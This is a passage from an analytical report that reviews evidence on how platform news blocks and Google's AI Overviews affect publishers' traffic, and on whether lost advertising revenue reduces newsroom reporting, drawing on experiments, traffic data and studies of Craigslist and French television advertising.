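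The audience measurement firm Nielsen recorded a larger fall. On the first day of the block, news sessions were 16.1% below the average of the previous six Thursdays, according to Mumbrella's *Consumption of news dropped immediately after Facebook's ban*. However, Nielsen tracked a different set of sites and included some reading on other platforms, and news reading may be low on a single Thursday for many reasons. Publishers also varied widely in how much they depended on Facebook. When Facebook removed news stories from its main feed in six countries a few years earlier, one Guatemalan site lost two-thirds of its traffic overnight, according to Nieman Lab's *Facebook's ban on sharing news stories has sent publishers' traffic tumbling* (2021).

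The block in Canada has lasted much longer. The Online News Act of June 2023 required Google and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to negotiate payments to news organisations. Google agreed to put $100 million a year into a fund for Canadian journalism. Meta finished removing news from both its platforms for users in Canada on August 9, 2023, and the block was still in force in June 2026.

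Most of the evidence on the effects of Meta's news block in Canada comes from the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a research group at McGill University and the University of Toronto. In *When journalism is turned off*, Parker, Park and colleagues (2024) followed the Facebook pages of Canadian outlets until the end of 2023. Engagement (reactions, comments and shares) fell by about 64% for national outlets and 85% for local ones. Some national outlets still had readers abroad who could see their posts. Almost half of the local outlets stopped posting on Facebook.

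A year after the block, the Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Old News, New Reality* (2024) compared late May and June of 2023 with the same weeks of 2024. Outlets had lost 85% of their engagement on Facebook and Instagram, and 43% across those two platforms plus YouTube, TikTok and X. The report estimates that Canadians saw news posts 11 million fewer times a day. The researchers calculated this by multiplying the lost engagement by ratios from studies of American users, which found 18 views for each reaction, comment or share on Facebook and 57 on Instagram. On Facebook, a loss of about 280,000 reactions, comments and shares a day therefore becomes 5 million lost views. If Canadians react to news more or less readily than Americans, the estimate is wrong in proportion. A view here means that a post appeared in somebody's feed, so the 11 million can't be compared with the lost visits to Spanish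 websites.

These before-and-after comparisons lack a proper comparison group, a weakness that Parker and colleagues acknowledge. This matters because news was declining on social media anyway. *The News Canadians Actually See* (Lavigne, Park and colleagues, 2026) examined almost 9 million posts by 856 Canadian news organisations from 2023 to 2025. Their posts on X fell by 55%, although X had not blocked news. X's algorithm gives news low priority, and outlets presumably saw less point in posting there.

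### Inactive on social media does not mean closed

The most widely repeated Canadian figure is the number of outlets that stopped posting. In June 2023, 770 outlets posted on at least one of the five platforms, and a year later 215 of them posted on none. Of those 215, 212 were local outlets, which was 30% of the local outlets in the sample.

The researchers counted social media accounts that had stopped posting and did not report whether the outlets were still publishing. Their director, Aengus Bridgman, correctly said that 200 outlets had gone "completely dark on socials", in a statement reproduced in Librarianship.ca's *Old News, New Reality*. An interview guest in Marketplace's *Meta's news blackout in Canada causes problems during election* (2025) wrongly cited the research as showing that more than 200 outlets "have gone under".

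Local newspapers have good reason to stop updating Facebook pages that their readers can no longer see, and many were not on other platforms to begin with. They can still print a paper and run a website. Some of the 212 may have closed, but these data don't show which ones closed and which only stopped using Facebook. Even if a newspaper did close, blaming Meta would require a comparison with similar outlets, since many local newspapers were already in financial trouble.

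There is some evidence of financial harm short of closure. Patterson (2024), writing for the publishers' trade body Digital Content Next, reports that Canadian publishers lost web traffic and revenue after the block. The evidence comes from interviews with affected publishers, so it shows that some were harmed but not the size of the average loss.

### What Google lost without European news

Only one of these episodes was a randomised experiment, and Google ran it. Paul Liu, an economist at Google, reports the results in *EU 2025 Report on the value of news content* (Liu, 2025). (A different Liu studied Google's opt-out setting.) For 11 weeks from November 14, 2024, Google removed more than 13,000 European news sites from the results it showed to a random 1% of users in eight EU countries. The removal covered Search, Google News and Discover, Google's feed of recommended articles. Another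 1% of users saw the usual results.

In Google's experiment, the number of daily users fell by 0.8% for Search and 5.5% for Discover. Search advertising revenue didn't change measurably, and the estimate was precise enough to make a fall of more than about 0.5% unlikely. Liu's *Our experiment on the value of European news content* (2025) reports that an outside firm later confirmed that Google had carried out the experiment and the calculations accurately.

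Publishers objected mainly to the interpretation. In *Google news revenue research 'self serving', 'pure propaganda' say industry experts* (Maher, 2025), Thomas Höppner, a competition lawyer who represents UK publishers in a claim against Google, argues that people who have used a near-monopoly for 20 years and don't know that anything is missing won't switch within ten weeks. News from outside Europe also stayed in the results, and the Argentine news site Infobae was among the five sites that gained the most clicks. Google replied that fewer than 2% of searches are for news and that it earns nothing from the vast majority of those.

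We can't tell from the experiment how many visits publishers would lose in total, because some users may have gone directly to a newspaper's site when it didn't appear in the results. The experiment is more useful for the previous section's question of how much an engine's owner would give up to keep reporters employed. Judging by about ten weeks of search advertising, the owner would give up very little. Losing news might hurt a chatbot more, because it has no page of other links to show instead.

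Blocking news had mixed effects on other activity on Facebook. Yu Song and Puneet Manchanda found that the Australian block reduced engagement with non-news content, according to MediaPost's *Seven-Day Drought* (2025). In Canada, Parker and colleagues found no drop in activity in political and community groups that had often shared news before the block.

### These studies measure reading, not reporting

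None of these studies measured what newsrooms reported. Athey and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence doesn't settle how aggregators affect investment in journalism, and suggest that later work could use data on newspaper employment and spending. The closest measure in Calzada and Gil's study is advertising revenue. The Canadian researchers counted posts, but an outlet can stop posting links while still publishing the same articles as before.

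Most of the episodes were also too short to change what newsrooms did, since an editor is unlikely to close an investigations desk over a few bad weeks. The German publishers held out for two weeks, AP stories were missing for seven, and Australia's block lasted just over one. Google News stayed closed in Spain for longer, but both studies stop in the first half of 2015. Canada's block is the best case for measuring the effect on output, because it has lasted for years and affected some outlets much more than others. A later section considers how such a study could work.

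Visits are a poor measure of journalistic output, because some outlets do far more original reporting than others. Athey and colleagues point out that the small Spanish outlets that lost readers might have been doing distinctive work or copying the large ones. If they were mostly copying, Google News had been sending readers to copies, and its closure could even have helped the newspapers that did the reporting. Copying was common. Calzada and Gil cite a study of 84 French outlets in which about half of the information published online was copied and pasted.

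### Why an answer engine could have the opposite effect

In Spain, Australia and Canada, platforms removed both news and the links to it from a service. An answer engine keeps the information but removes the need to click. Suppose a story would interest 100 people, 40 of whom would find it on the publisher's site without help. An aggregator shows all 100 a headline, and 60 click. An answer engine gives all 100 the main facts, and 20 click.

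| | People who learn the main facts | Visits to the publisher |
|---|---|---|
| No intermediary | 40 | 40 |
| Aggregator | at least 60 | 60 |
| Answer engine | 100 | 20 |

The publisher would lose 20 visits if the aggregator closed, but gain 20 if the answer engine closed. These numbers are invented, but they show why we can't use evidence that Google News helped publishers to determine whether AI Overviews do. The answer engine also leaves the public better informed about this story, at least until the loss of visits affects what the publisher can report next.

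The Spanish data contain a hint of this reversal. Many people use a newspaper's home page to skim headlines and opening lines, and Google News let them do that without visiting the newspaper. While it was available, home pages got fewer views, but articles, which it couldn't replace, gained readers. An answer engine replaces the article too. This is only a hint because Google News also linked straight to articles, so readers who clicked had less need to visit the home page.

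Canadian Facebook users got around the block by posting screenshots of news articles, which is a closer parallel to AI Overviews. In a sample of groups that Parker and colleagues examined, posts with such screenshots rose from about 19 a week to 68. In the political groups, screenshots drew as much total engagement as news links had before the block, even though there were fewer screenshots. People could therefore keep discussing the news without visiting the publisher's site. A screenshot is a more extreme case than an AI Overview because it has no link. The researchers also did not measure how many of the earlier links people had opened.

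The AP dispute is the best counterexample. Google hosted substantial AP stories, which seems to have made people more likely to visit other news sites. A good answer about a local scandal could similarly send some readers to the newspaper that uncovered it. But AP stories were often shorter versions of what local newspapers had published, so a reader who wanted more knew where to find it. An answer engine can draw on the local newspaper as well as the AP, and can respond to follow-up questions, so readers have fewer reasons to click. Experiments on AI Overviews can directly measure how often they still do.

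The earlier episodes are more informative about people who switch to an answer engine from a service that used to send them to publishers. Publishers lose those referrals, much as they did in Spain, and the damage depends on how many readers return by another route. Before Google News closed there, about a quarter of its users' reading came through the service, and they replaced only part of that afterwards. In Canada, only 41% of Facebook users knew about the block in 2026, according to the Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Canada's online information ecosystem has fundamentally changed* (2026). Among those who knew, 45% said they now visited news websites directly, and about a quarter had changed nothing or had disengaged from news. These readers had lost access to news on a service they used. Someone who has received a satisfactory answer has less reason to look for the article, so publishers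 should expect fewer answer-engine users to come back.

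## Experiments and traffic data on AI-written answers

The most direct evidence on whether answers replace visits comes from a randomised experiment. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in the Chrome browser on a desktop computer. They paid each person to keep a browser extension installed for two weeks, and the extension randomly assigned people to three groups:

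- 396 people saw Google as usual.
- 374 people saw Google without AI Overviews. The extension removed each one as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the gap.
- 295 people went to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-like version of search, whenever they searched.

For the second group, the extension also recorded which searches would have produced an Overview, so the researchers could compare the same kinds of search across groups. More than 95% of people in the first two groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

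### What happened when the Overviews disappeared

Agarwal and Sen first released their results in April 2026 and revised them in June. According to the trade site PPC Land, the revision covers 68,089 searches by the first two groups, and about 41% of those searches triggered an Overview. On those searches, the results were as follows:

| | Overview shown | Overview hidden | Effect of showing it | Effect of hiding it |
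|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside sites per search | 0.37 | 0.62 | −39.8% | +66% |
| Searches with no click to an outside site | 73% | 54% | +34.5% | −26% |

The last two columns give the same gap as a percentage of different baselines. The study's headline figures, 39.8% and 34.5%, are relative to the group without Overviews. Another widely quoted figure, an 88% rise in clicks, is relative to the group with Overviews and covers only searches where the Overview was at the top of the page. In the April draft, clicks on those searches rose from 0.32 to 0.60 when the extension hid the Overview, so showing the Overview cut clicks by 47%.

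Two checks suggest that the Overviews caused the difference. On searches that didn't trigger an Overview, the two groups clicked about equally often (0.63 and 0.66 times per search in the April draft). When the researchers rotated the groups after two weeks, people who started seeing Overviews clicked less and people who stopped seeing them clicked more, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren’t Lower Quality*.

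Clicks on ads in the search results didn't change measurably. These clicks were rare, at about 0.02 per search that triggered an Overview, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

The loss fell mostly on the sites that Google ranked highest. When an Overview was at the top of the page, the first ordinary result got 0.12 clicks per search, compared with 0.23 without the Overview. Overviews lower on the page had no measurable effect. An Overview at the top both answers the question and pushes the links down, and the extension reversed both changes at once, so the experiment can't show how many people stopped because they were satisfied and how many didn't scroll. Publishers lose the visit either way, but a change in page layout could recover only the visits lost because people didn't scroll.

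### The loss across all searches

The 39.8% loss applies only to searches that trigger an Overview. Those searches lose 0.25 clicks each and make up 41% of the total, so the average loss over all searches is about 0.10 clicks. People with ordinary Google made 0.53 clicks per search and would have made about 0.63 without Overviews, so the overall loss is about 16%.

The April draft also compares the two groups directly across all searches. The averages are 0.52 and 0.64, a difference of 19%. Some of that gap comes from searches that had no Overview in either group, where the difference was small enough to be due to chance, so 16% is probably the better estimate.

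If Overviews lead people to search more, as Google says, the extra searches could make up for fewer clicks per search. In the April draft, people with Overviews made an average of 98 searches over the two weeks, and people without them made 93. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the margin of error is also wide enough to include an increase in searches that would cancel the loss of clicks. Each person's total clicks over the whole period are a better test because they include clicks from any extra searches. People with Overviews made about 51 clicks and people without them made about 60, so the loss was still around 15%.

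Few of the remaining clicks came from the Overviews' own links. Agarwal and Sen report that these accounted for about 8% of all clicks.

The participants were paid volunteers on desktop computers. The results may differ on phones, where an Overview fills more of the screen. The April draft found a larger effect among people comfortable with AI tools. If the volunteers were more comfortable with AI than the average Google user, the experiment overstates the loss.

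### Google's case that the lost clicks were worth little

Google argues that Overviews mostly remove visits that publishers wouldn't miss. Liz Reid, who runs Google Search, has said that Overviews reduce "bounce clicks", in which someone opens a page and leaves almost immediately, and that the remaining clicks are of higher quality. Search Engine Journal notes that Google hasn't released data to support the claim about bounce clicks.

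Agarwal and Sen tested this in their June revision by measuring what people did after clicking. In both groups, about 18% of visits were bounces, meaning they ended within ten seconds without any further action. If the extra clicks in the group without Overviews had been mostly worthless, that group's share would have been much higher. It would have been about 31% if half of the 0.25 extra clicks had been bounces, and about 51% if all of them had been. People in both groups also stayed for similar lengths of time and returned to the results page at similar rates, after about four in ten clicks.

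This is good evidence against the claim that Overviews mainly eliminate bounces. It doesn't show that the lost visits were worth as much to publishers as the others, because the researchers didn't measure subscriptions or advertising income, and a reader can spend two minutes on an article and never return. However, VandeHei (2026), in *Publishers are losing Google traffic as AI answers replace links*, argues that readers from search tend to be more valuable than those from social media because they come with a specific need. VandeHei runs a publisher, Axios, and gives no figures for this.

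Google could also argue that a better service justifies publishers' losses. Agarwal and Sen found no sign of a better service in their closing survey. Both groups gave Google about 4 out of 5 for overall satisfaction and for the quality of information, and they found information equally easy to find. But most people hadn't noticed that anything was missing, so it isn't surprising that their opinion of Google stayed the same. The result makes a large benefit unlikely, but the survey could have missed a small one, such as saving ten seconds on each of forty searches.

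AI Mode seems to send even fewer people to other sites. Its users made 0.36 outside clicks per search, about a third fewer than the 0.53 for people with ordinary Google. This probably understates the difference, because the researchers counted a whole AI Mode conversation as one search. However, many people in the AI Mode group dropped out or found ways around it, and those who stayed may have been unusually willing to rely on AI. Even they rated their satisfaction more than a point lower than people with ordinary Google did. The researchers treat this part of the experiment as exploratory.

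### Comparing searches instead of people

Before this experiment, the most cited evidence came from the Pew Research Center, which in 2025 studied more than 68,000 Google searches by about 900 American adults. According to Tech-Now's *Google AI Overviews Slash Click-Through Rates Almost in Half*, people clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% for pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits.

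Pew compared searches that produced an AI summary with different searches that did not. Google shows the summaries mainly for questions, and people might click less on searches like these anyway if the ordinary results already display the answer. PPC Land reports that Google dismissed the study as having "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset".

The experiment suggests how much this matters. In the April draft, people with ordinary Google made 0.38 clicks per search with an Overview and 0.63 per search without one. Comparing those figures, as Pew did with its own data, would put the loss at 40%, close to the experimental effect of 38% reported in that draft. The estimates were close because the two kinds of search happened to attract similar numbers of clicks when the extension hid the Overviews. That may not have been true of Pew's sample, but the objection now looks less serious than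 it did in 2025.

Comparisons over time are harder to trust. PPC Land reports that a study by the marketing firm Seer Interactive found that the click-through rate on searches with Overviews fell 61% between June 2024 and September 2025. The rate for paid links on the same searches fell 68%. Because the experiment found no measurable effect on paid links, something other than Overviews probably reduced clicks in Seer's data.

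### Why the loss on Wikipedia looks so small

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan measured the effect on a publisher, using the matched Wikipedia articles described earlier. In the October 2026 version of their study, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan report these average monthly visits from search engines to each article in the English–German sample:

| | December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Change |
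|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |

English articles kept 84.3% of their search visits after the US launch, and German articles kept 89.2%. The ratio is about 0.945, so English visits were 5.45% lower than if they had followed the German trend. The French comparison gives a fall of 4.82%. Without a comparison to other languages, the effect would have seemed almost three times as large.

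These results are compatible with the experiment's much larger figure of 39.8%, which is the loss on searches that show an Overview. The Wikipedia estimate also covers the many readers who never saw one. The US accounts for about 40% of the English edition's traffic, and Google for about 90% of searches. If Overviews cut clicks by 16% across all of Google's US searches, as in the experiment, English Wikipedia should lose about 0.40 × 0.90 × 16%, or 5.8%.

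The match is partly luck. Overviews were probably less common in 2024 than in the 2026 experiment, since outside audits in 2025 found them on only about 18% of searches. That should have made Wikipedia's loss smaller. But Google extended Overviews to the United Kingdom, India and four other countries in August 2024, which exposed more of Wikipedia's English-language readers to them. Wikipedia is also unusual because Overviews can easily summarise its short factual passages but also cite it very often.

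The direction of the Wikipedia result is more certain than its size. A comparison with Japanese articles gives a fall of 16.5%, but that comparison had to end before Overviews reached Japan in August 2024. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also calculated how badly the parallel-trends assumption could fail before their result became uncertain. The German result holds if later divergences between the two languages that were not caused by Overviews were no more than 40% of the largest one before the launch. The limit for French is 35%, and both margins are fairly small. Earlier versions of the estimate seem to have been higher, since *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites the same study for a fall of about 15%.

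Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that English Wikipedia lost about 100 million search visits a month. Wikipedia carries no advertising, but a commercial site that lost the same number would earn $0.9 million to $3.1 million less a month at typical advertising rates, or roughly 1 to 3 cents per lost visit.

### Why Reddit may have gained

Some sites may benefit from Overviews. Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, studied Reddit, a discussion site divided into communities. Google includes Reddit's adult communities in ordinary search results but keeps them out of Overviews, so the researchers used about 34,000 of them as a comparison group for about 71,000 other communities. After Overviews expanded internationally in August 2024, daily comments rose by 12.0% and the number of people commenting rose by 12.4% in the other communities,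 relative to the adult ones.

The study measured comments, not visits, so a community could have gained commenters while losing silent readers. The comparison group, adult communities, is also a weak point. The average ordinary community gained about 9.2 comments a day, while the average adult community lost about 3.4. The estimated effect of 12.6 is the difference between these, so more than a quarter of it comes from the decline in adult communities. The US presidential election also took place during the period and presumably gave people more to argue about in ordinary communities than in adult ones.

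Still, Reddit could plausibly gain where other sites lose, because AI Overviews could make it more visible. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan point out that Reddit doesn't usually rank near the top of ordinary results but is one of the sources that Overviews cite most. A newspaper that already ranks first for its own story has more to lose.

The type of content may matter too. Zhang and colleagues used an AI model to separate communities that mainly offer facts from those that offer opinions, advice and personal experience. The experience-based communities gained 17.6 comments a day and the factual ones 7.7, although these are absolute numbers and the communities may have differed in size. After Google launched AI Mode worldwide in August 2025, the experience-based communities' extra gain in comments disappeared, and their extra gain in commenters shrank by 59%. AI Mode can answer follow-up questions,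 so people may have had less need to join the discussion.

Zhang and colleagues class news as factual content, which readers can often get from a summary. A newspaper's columns and readers' comments might attract people as Reddit does. But a finding that an AI company ignored its own safety test is easier to summarise, so the Reddit result gives little reason to expect people to visit the site of the newsroom that uncovered it.

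### Publishers' traffic has fallen further

Publishers' own figures show much larger losses than these studies would predict. According to Abu-Fadel, Chartbeat recorded a 40% fall in Google Search referrals between July 2025 and July 2026, twice as steep as the fall in the previous year. VandeHei reports that over two years, search referrals fell by 60% for small publishers, 47% for medium-sized ones and 22% for large ones.

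Overviews alone are unlikely to explain the 40% fall. If each one cuts clicks by about 40%, Google would have had to go from showing none in July 2025 to showing one on every search a year later. A more realistic guess is that overviews went from appearing on 18% of searches, the share outside audits found in 2025, to 41%, the share in the experiment. Clicks would then have been about 93% of what they would be without overviews at the start and 84% at the end, a fall of 10%. This is very rough because the two shares come from different samples, but it suggests that other causes explain most of the decline.

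Some of those causes are other answer engines. AI Mode spread during the same year, and people can ask a chatbot instead of searching. Zhang and colleagues cite Padilla and colleagues, who found that people who adopted AI chatbots made about 20% fewer searches, and that the resulting losses in browsing fell mainly on smaller sites. Chatbots send few readers to publishers. In Chartbeat data reported in Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026), chatbots accounted for less than 1% of publishers' page views, even after referrals from ChatGPT had more than tripled in a year.

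Other causes have nothing to do with AI:

- **Elections and big stories.** Similarweb estimates that US traffic to about 100 leading news sites fell by 30% between November 2024 and August 2026, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Axios says AI is breaking the link economy*. The starting point was the month of a presidential election and the highest point in the series. An analysis by the trade publication Press Gazette, reported in Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Top US news sites lost 32% of traffic since 2024*, found a 37% fall for the 50 largest US news sites. It started in July 2024, when Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race.
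- **Ranking changes.** Google regularly changes how it orders results, and a site that drops from first place to fifth loses clicks with or without an Overview. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) notes that Google made a major update in August 2024, three months after Overviews launched in the United States.
- **Less interest in news.** The same study found that direct visits to publishers also fell after May 2024. People who type in a newspaper's address don't pass through Google's results, so Overviews can't have intercepted them, though some may have first found the newspaper through search.
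- **Social media.** Facebook and X now send fewer readers to news sites. This lowers total traffic, as in the Similarweb and Press Gazette figures, but not Chartbeat's count of Google referrals.

The measured fall in search traffic can depend heavily on the starting month. Tobitt (2026) reports in *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025* that Google Search referrals fell by a third in the year to November 2025, but were only 21% lower than in May 2023. If both figures cover the same publishers, referrals in November 2024 must have been about 18% higher than in May 2023, even though Overviews had already launched. The one-year comparison therefore starts from a high point, in the month of the US election.

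Falling interest in news explains the latest year less well. Southern (2026), in *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers*, reports that direct visits to publishers grew while referrals from Google fell. July 2025 also wasn't an election month in the United States. A change in how people use search, or in what Google shows them, fits that pattern better.

Search's share of traffic is a less useful measure. Search Engine Land's *Google traffic to news publishers is steady, but it isn’t traditional Search* describes Chartbeat data for 565 US and UK news publishers, in which search supplied 19% of traffic in July 2025, little changed since 2019. But that figure includes Google's Discover feed, which had become the larger source of Google referrals, so readers arriving from Discover could have hidden a fall in ordinary search. Southern (2026) reports in *Search Share Fell To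 12% For North American Publishers* that search supplied 12% of these publishers' page views by the third quarter of 2026, but cautions that a lower share doesn't by itself mean fewer page views from search.

Publishers' total traffic can fall much less than their search traffic. Axios reports that their page views from Google Search fell by 34% between December 2024 and December 2025, while their total page views fell by only 6%. It attributes the 6% fall partly to a quieter year for elections and news. Advertising revenue depends more closely on total page views than on page views from search.

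### How much of this applies to news

The 39.8% in Agarwal and Sen's experiment covers clicks to all kinds of outside sites, from shops to encyclopedias. The effect on news depends partly on how often a news search triggers an Overview. To measure this, Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending US searches through Google between March 13 and April 21, 2026. Only 13.7% produced an Overview, a third of the rate in the experiment, and the rate for politics was even lower. The last column below estimates the share of clicks lost if each Overview has the same effect as in the experiment.

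| Type of search | Share with an Overview | Estimated loss of clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 7.5% | 3% |
| Law and government | 9.6% | 4% |
| Technology | 18.5% | 7% |
| Business and finance | 26.2% | 10% |
| All trending searches | 13.7% | 5% |
| Searches phrased as questions | 64.7% | 26% |

The estimates assume that if Google hid all Overviews, news searches that now show one would attract about as many clicks as those that don't. This was roughly true of searches in the experiment. Trending searches are a better guide to news searches than to searches in general, but half of this sample was about sport. The researchers also counted each search term equally, however many people typed it. The technology figure is based on only 464 searches.

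Informational searches accounted for almost all the measurable loss in the experiment. PPC Land reports that navigational searches, in which people look for a particular site, showed no significant effect, though the sample was small. People who search Google for a newspaper by name probably still reach it.

A news organisation can lose clicks even when an Overview doesn't use its work. Xu and colleagues found that about 30% of the sites cited in Overviews didn't appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same search. A newspaper at the top of those results may therefore lose a reader to an answer that draws on other publishers. At least half of the cited pages carried display advertising, so many of the lost clicks would have brought in advertising revenue.

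Stories about AI developers often fall under business or technology, where Overviews are more common than in politics. The wording of a search matters more than its topic. In the sample, 73% of searches beginning with "why" and 84% of those beginning with "how" produced an Overview, compared with 9.5% of searches that weren't questions. When a regulator fines an AI company, people who search for the company's name that day will mostly see links to news stories, while someone who asks a week later why the regulator fined it will probably get a written answer.

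## Whether lost revenue reduces what newsrooms produce

Answer engines are too new for good evidence on whether publishers that lose revenue to them produce less reporting as a result. But economists have studied two older events that took advertising away from newspapers for reasons unrelated to their journalism. Craigslist, a website of mostly free classified ads, spread across the United States between 1995 and 2009, and French television began to carry brand advertising in 1968.

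### What newspapers cut after Craigslist arrived

Classified ads for things like cars, jobs and apartments brought in about 30% of US newspapers' revenue around 2000, according to *The Surprising Link Between Craigslist, Classified Ads, and Political Polarization* (Butts, 2025). Craigslist let people post such ads free but carried no news, so it took income from newspapers without giving their readers another source of news. It opened one local site at a time, covering 115 places by 2005 and 331 by 2008.

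Djourelova, Durante and Martin (2021), in *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers*, followed more than 1,500 newspapers and compared those in counties Craigslist had reached with those in counties it hadn't. Craigslist tended to arrive earlier in places with more people and better internet access, so the researchers adjusted for both. After that adjustment, when Craigslist arrived had no relation to the circulation or staffing of local newspapers.

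On average, newspapers cut about 6% of their jobs after Craigslist arrived. Almost all of the effect came from newspapers that had a classified ads manager in 2000, and so had the most to lose. The table shows how much more those newspapers changed than the others, as a percentage of the average for all newspapers.

| Outcome | Extra change at newspapers that relied on classified ads |
|---|---|
| All listed jobs | −14% |
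| News executives and editors | −9% |
| Editors covering politics | −24% |
| Editors covering sport or entertainment | No significant change |
| Circulation per person | −4% |

The staff figures come from trade yearbooks that listed about 21 positions per newspaper, mostly managers and editors, so they don't show how many reporters lost their jobs. The politics category is also broad, because it includes any editor whose job title contained a word such as "government", "city" or "local".

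Political coverage also fell, though by how much is uncertain. The 2021 draft found about 30% fewer articles naming local members of Congress and candidates, but no drop for national party leaders, whom newspapers can cover with agency copy. Butts, describing the later version of the study, reports a 12% drop for local congressional candidates and similar declines for state and national politicians. The abstract of the published version, Djourelova, Durante and Martin (2025), confirms that newspapers lost politics editors and political coverage.

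Craigslist had no measurable effect on the number of newspapers or the number of pages they printed, so counting only closures or pages would miss the harm to newspapers. Readers seem to have noticed that harm, because the decline in readership came from the kinds of people who usually read general news, not from those who usually read the classifieds. Surveys and browsing records showed no sign that readers got more news elsewhere.

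Voters changed their behaviour as well. In counties whose newspapers relied on classified ads, the gap between a party's vote for president and its vote for Congress shrank by about 13%, which suggests that people were choosing local candidates by party label. Ideologically extreme House candidates also did better, but turnout didn't clearly change. These results show that losing local political coverage matters, but they may not extend to oversight of AI, because local newspapers routinely cover their members of Congress and hardly ever cover AI developers.

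Gregory Martin, one of the economists, told Butts that the newspapers cut coverage of local politics first. Political reporting cost more to produce than sport or entertainment and didn't necessarily attract readers, so classified ads had been subsidising it. Investigations of AI developers are also expensive, though editors might protect them if AI interests readers more than local government does.

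### What French newspapers cut when television took their advertisers

*Newspapers in Times of Low Advertising Revenues* (Angelucci and Cagé, 2017) compares French national and local newspapers after state television began carrying brand advertising. The government announced the change in October 1967, and the first commercial aired a year later. Television carried two minutes of advertising a day in 1968 and a little over 12 in 1971, too little to change many people's reading habits. But it gave national brands an alternative to advertising in national newspapers. Local newspapers served as the comparison group because they depended more on local businesses and classified ads.

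Relative to local newspapers, national newspapers lost 24% of their advertising revenue and cut their number of journalists by 21%. The space they gave to news stayed the same, and Angelucci and Cagé infer that they filled it with material that took less reporting, such as softer news. Their count of journalists covers everyone with a press card, including reporters and freelancers, so it measures reporting capacity better than the American yearbooks do, but it covers only 11 national newspapers.

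When the French newspapers lost advertisers, they cut their subscription prices by 11%, although they might have been expected to charge readers more. Their revenue from sales fell by 13%. Angelucci and Cagé explain this with a model in which advertisers' money gives a newspaper a reason to attract readers by hiring journalists. When advertisers pay less, the newspaper hires fewer journalists. Readers who want in-depth reporting then have less reason to buy the newspaper, and the remaining readers care more about the price.

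Answer engines reduce the number of readers, not what advertisers will pay to reach each one. For a newspaper funded by advertising, losing readers should have a similar effect to a fall in ad prices. Either way, a better article brings in less extra money, so the newspaper has less reason to spend on reporting. A newspaper funded by subscriptions could instead spend more on reporting that an AI summary can't replace.

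### What publishers did between ChatGPT and AI Overviews

*Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, by Hangcheng Zhao and Ron Berman, looked for early responses to AI at 30 large news sites from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to May 2024. About 75% of the sites instructed AI companies' crawlers not to access their pages, starting in mid-2023.

Blocking the crawlers doesn't seem to have protected traffic. In the six weeks after a site blocked them, its weekly visits fell by about 7% relative to sites that hadn't. Three sources of traffic data gave similar estimates, but only one was statistically significant at the usual 95% level. After about 20 weeks, the estimated loss was no longer statistically significant. Smaller publishers, ranked from 101st to 500th, showed no loss.

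Zhao and Berman suggest that once publishers blocked AI crawlers, chatbots mentioned those publishers less often, so fewer people thought of visiting their sites. The speed of the fall in visits makes this doubtful, because some of the crawlers collected training data, and blocking those doesn't remove anything from a model already trained.

Zhao and Berman found no sign that publishers used AI to produce more text. The number of article elements in the code of publishers' web pages fell by 31% relative to large retail sites, although this result was only marginally significant after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested. A redesign can also change this number without changing how many articles a newsroom writes. Publishers added interactive features and advertising technology much faster than the retail sites did.

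Vacancies for writers and editors didn't drop suddenly after ChatGPT's launch. They made up a growing share of all vacancies at these publishers, but only because editorial hiring declined more slowly than hiring overall. Vacancies are also a poor measure of employment. If a newsroom lays off ten people and advertises one new post, the data show one vacancy and no layoffs.

These results provide little evidence about the effect of answer engines on newsrooms, because the period they cover ends just as AI Overviews began. They also cover only 30 publishers, which include CNN, ESPN and the celebrity site TMZ but no small local newspapers.

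### Job cuts that publishers link to AI search

More recent cases fit the claim that lost search traffic leads to newsroom job cuts. *Business Insider to cut 25% of staff* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Business Insider, one of Zhao and Berman's 30 publishers, was cutting about 25% of its staff in December 2026 as AI answers reduced its search traffic. The company also planned to reorganise around individual journalists, so the loss of reporting may be smaller than 25%. In October 2026, the publisher Future made redundancies at its technology titles. *Fresh redundancies at Future as tech brands hurt by AI Overviews* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the UK audience of one of them, Tom's Guide, was 55% smaller than before AI Overviews launched.

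Neither case has a comparison group, and a company cutting jobs may prefer to blame something outside its control. Newsrooms also lose staff for reasons unrelated to their traffic. *Journalism job cuts in 2026 tracked* (Tobitt, 2026) includes Sherwood News, which lost staff when a financial technology company cut 10% of its jobs.

National totals can't isolate the effect of AI either. US newspapers employed about 365,000 people in 2005, compared with about 92,000 in Northwestern University figures reported by The Gazette. Much of that decline happened before anyone used an answer engine. Angelucci and Cagé note that the average US newspaper had 23.5 journalists in 2015, down from 39 in 2001. New outlets also complicate the count. The Medill Local News Initiative's *The State of Local News 2025* (2025) describes continuing closures alongside a growing number of local digital-only sites, many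 of them thriving.

### Why volunteers responded sooner

After ChatGPT's launch, output fell most clearly on sites that don't pay their contributors. One is Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) compared it with similar sites in Russia and China, where access to ChatGPT was limited, and with mathematics forums, whose questions ChatGPT answered less well. Within six months of the launch, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to those sites. Experienced and inexperienced users cut back by similar amounts, so the decline wasn't limited to beginners' questions.

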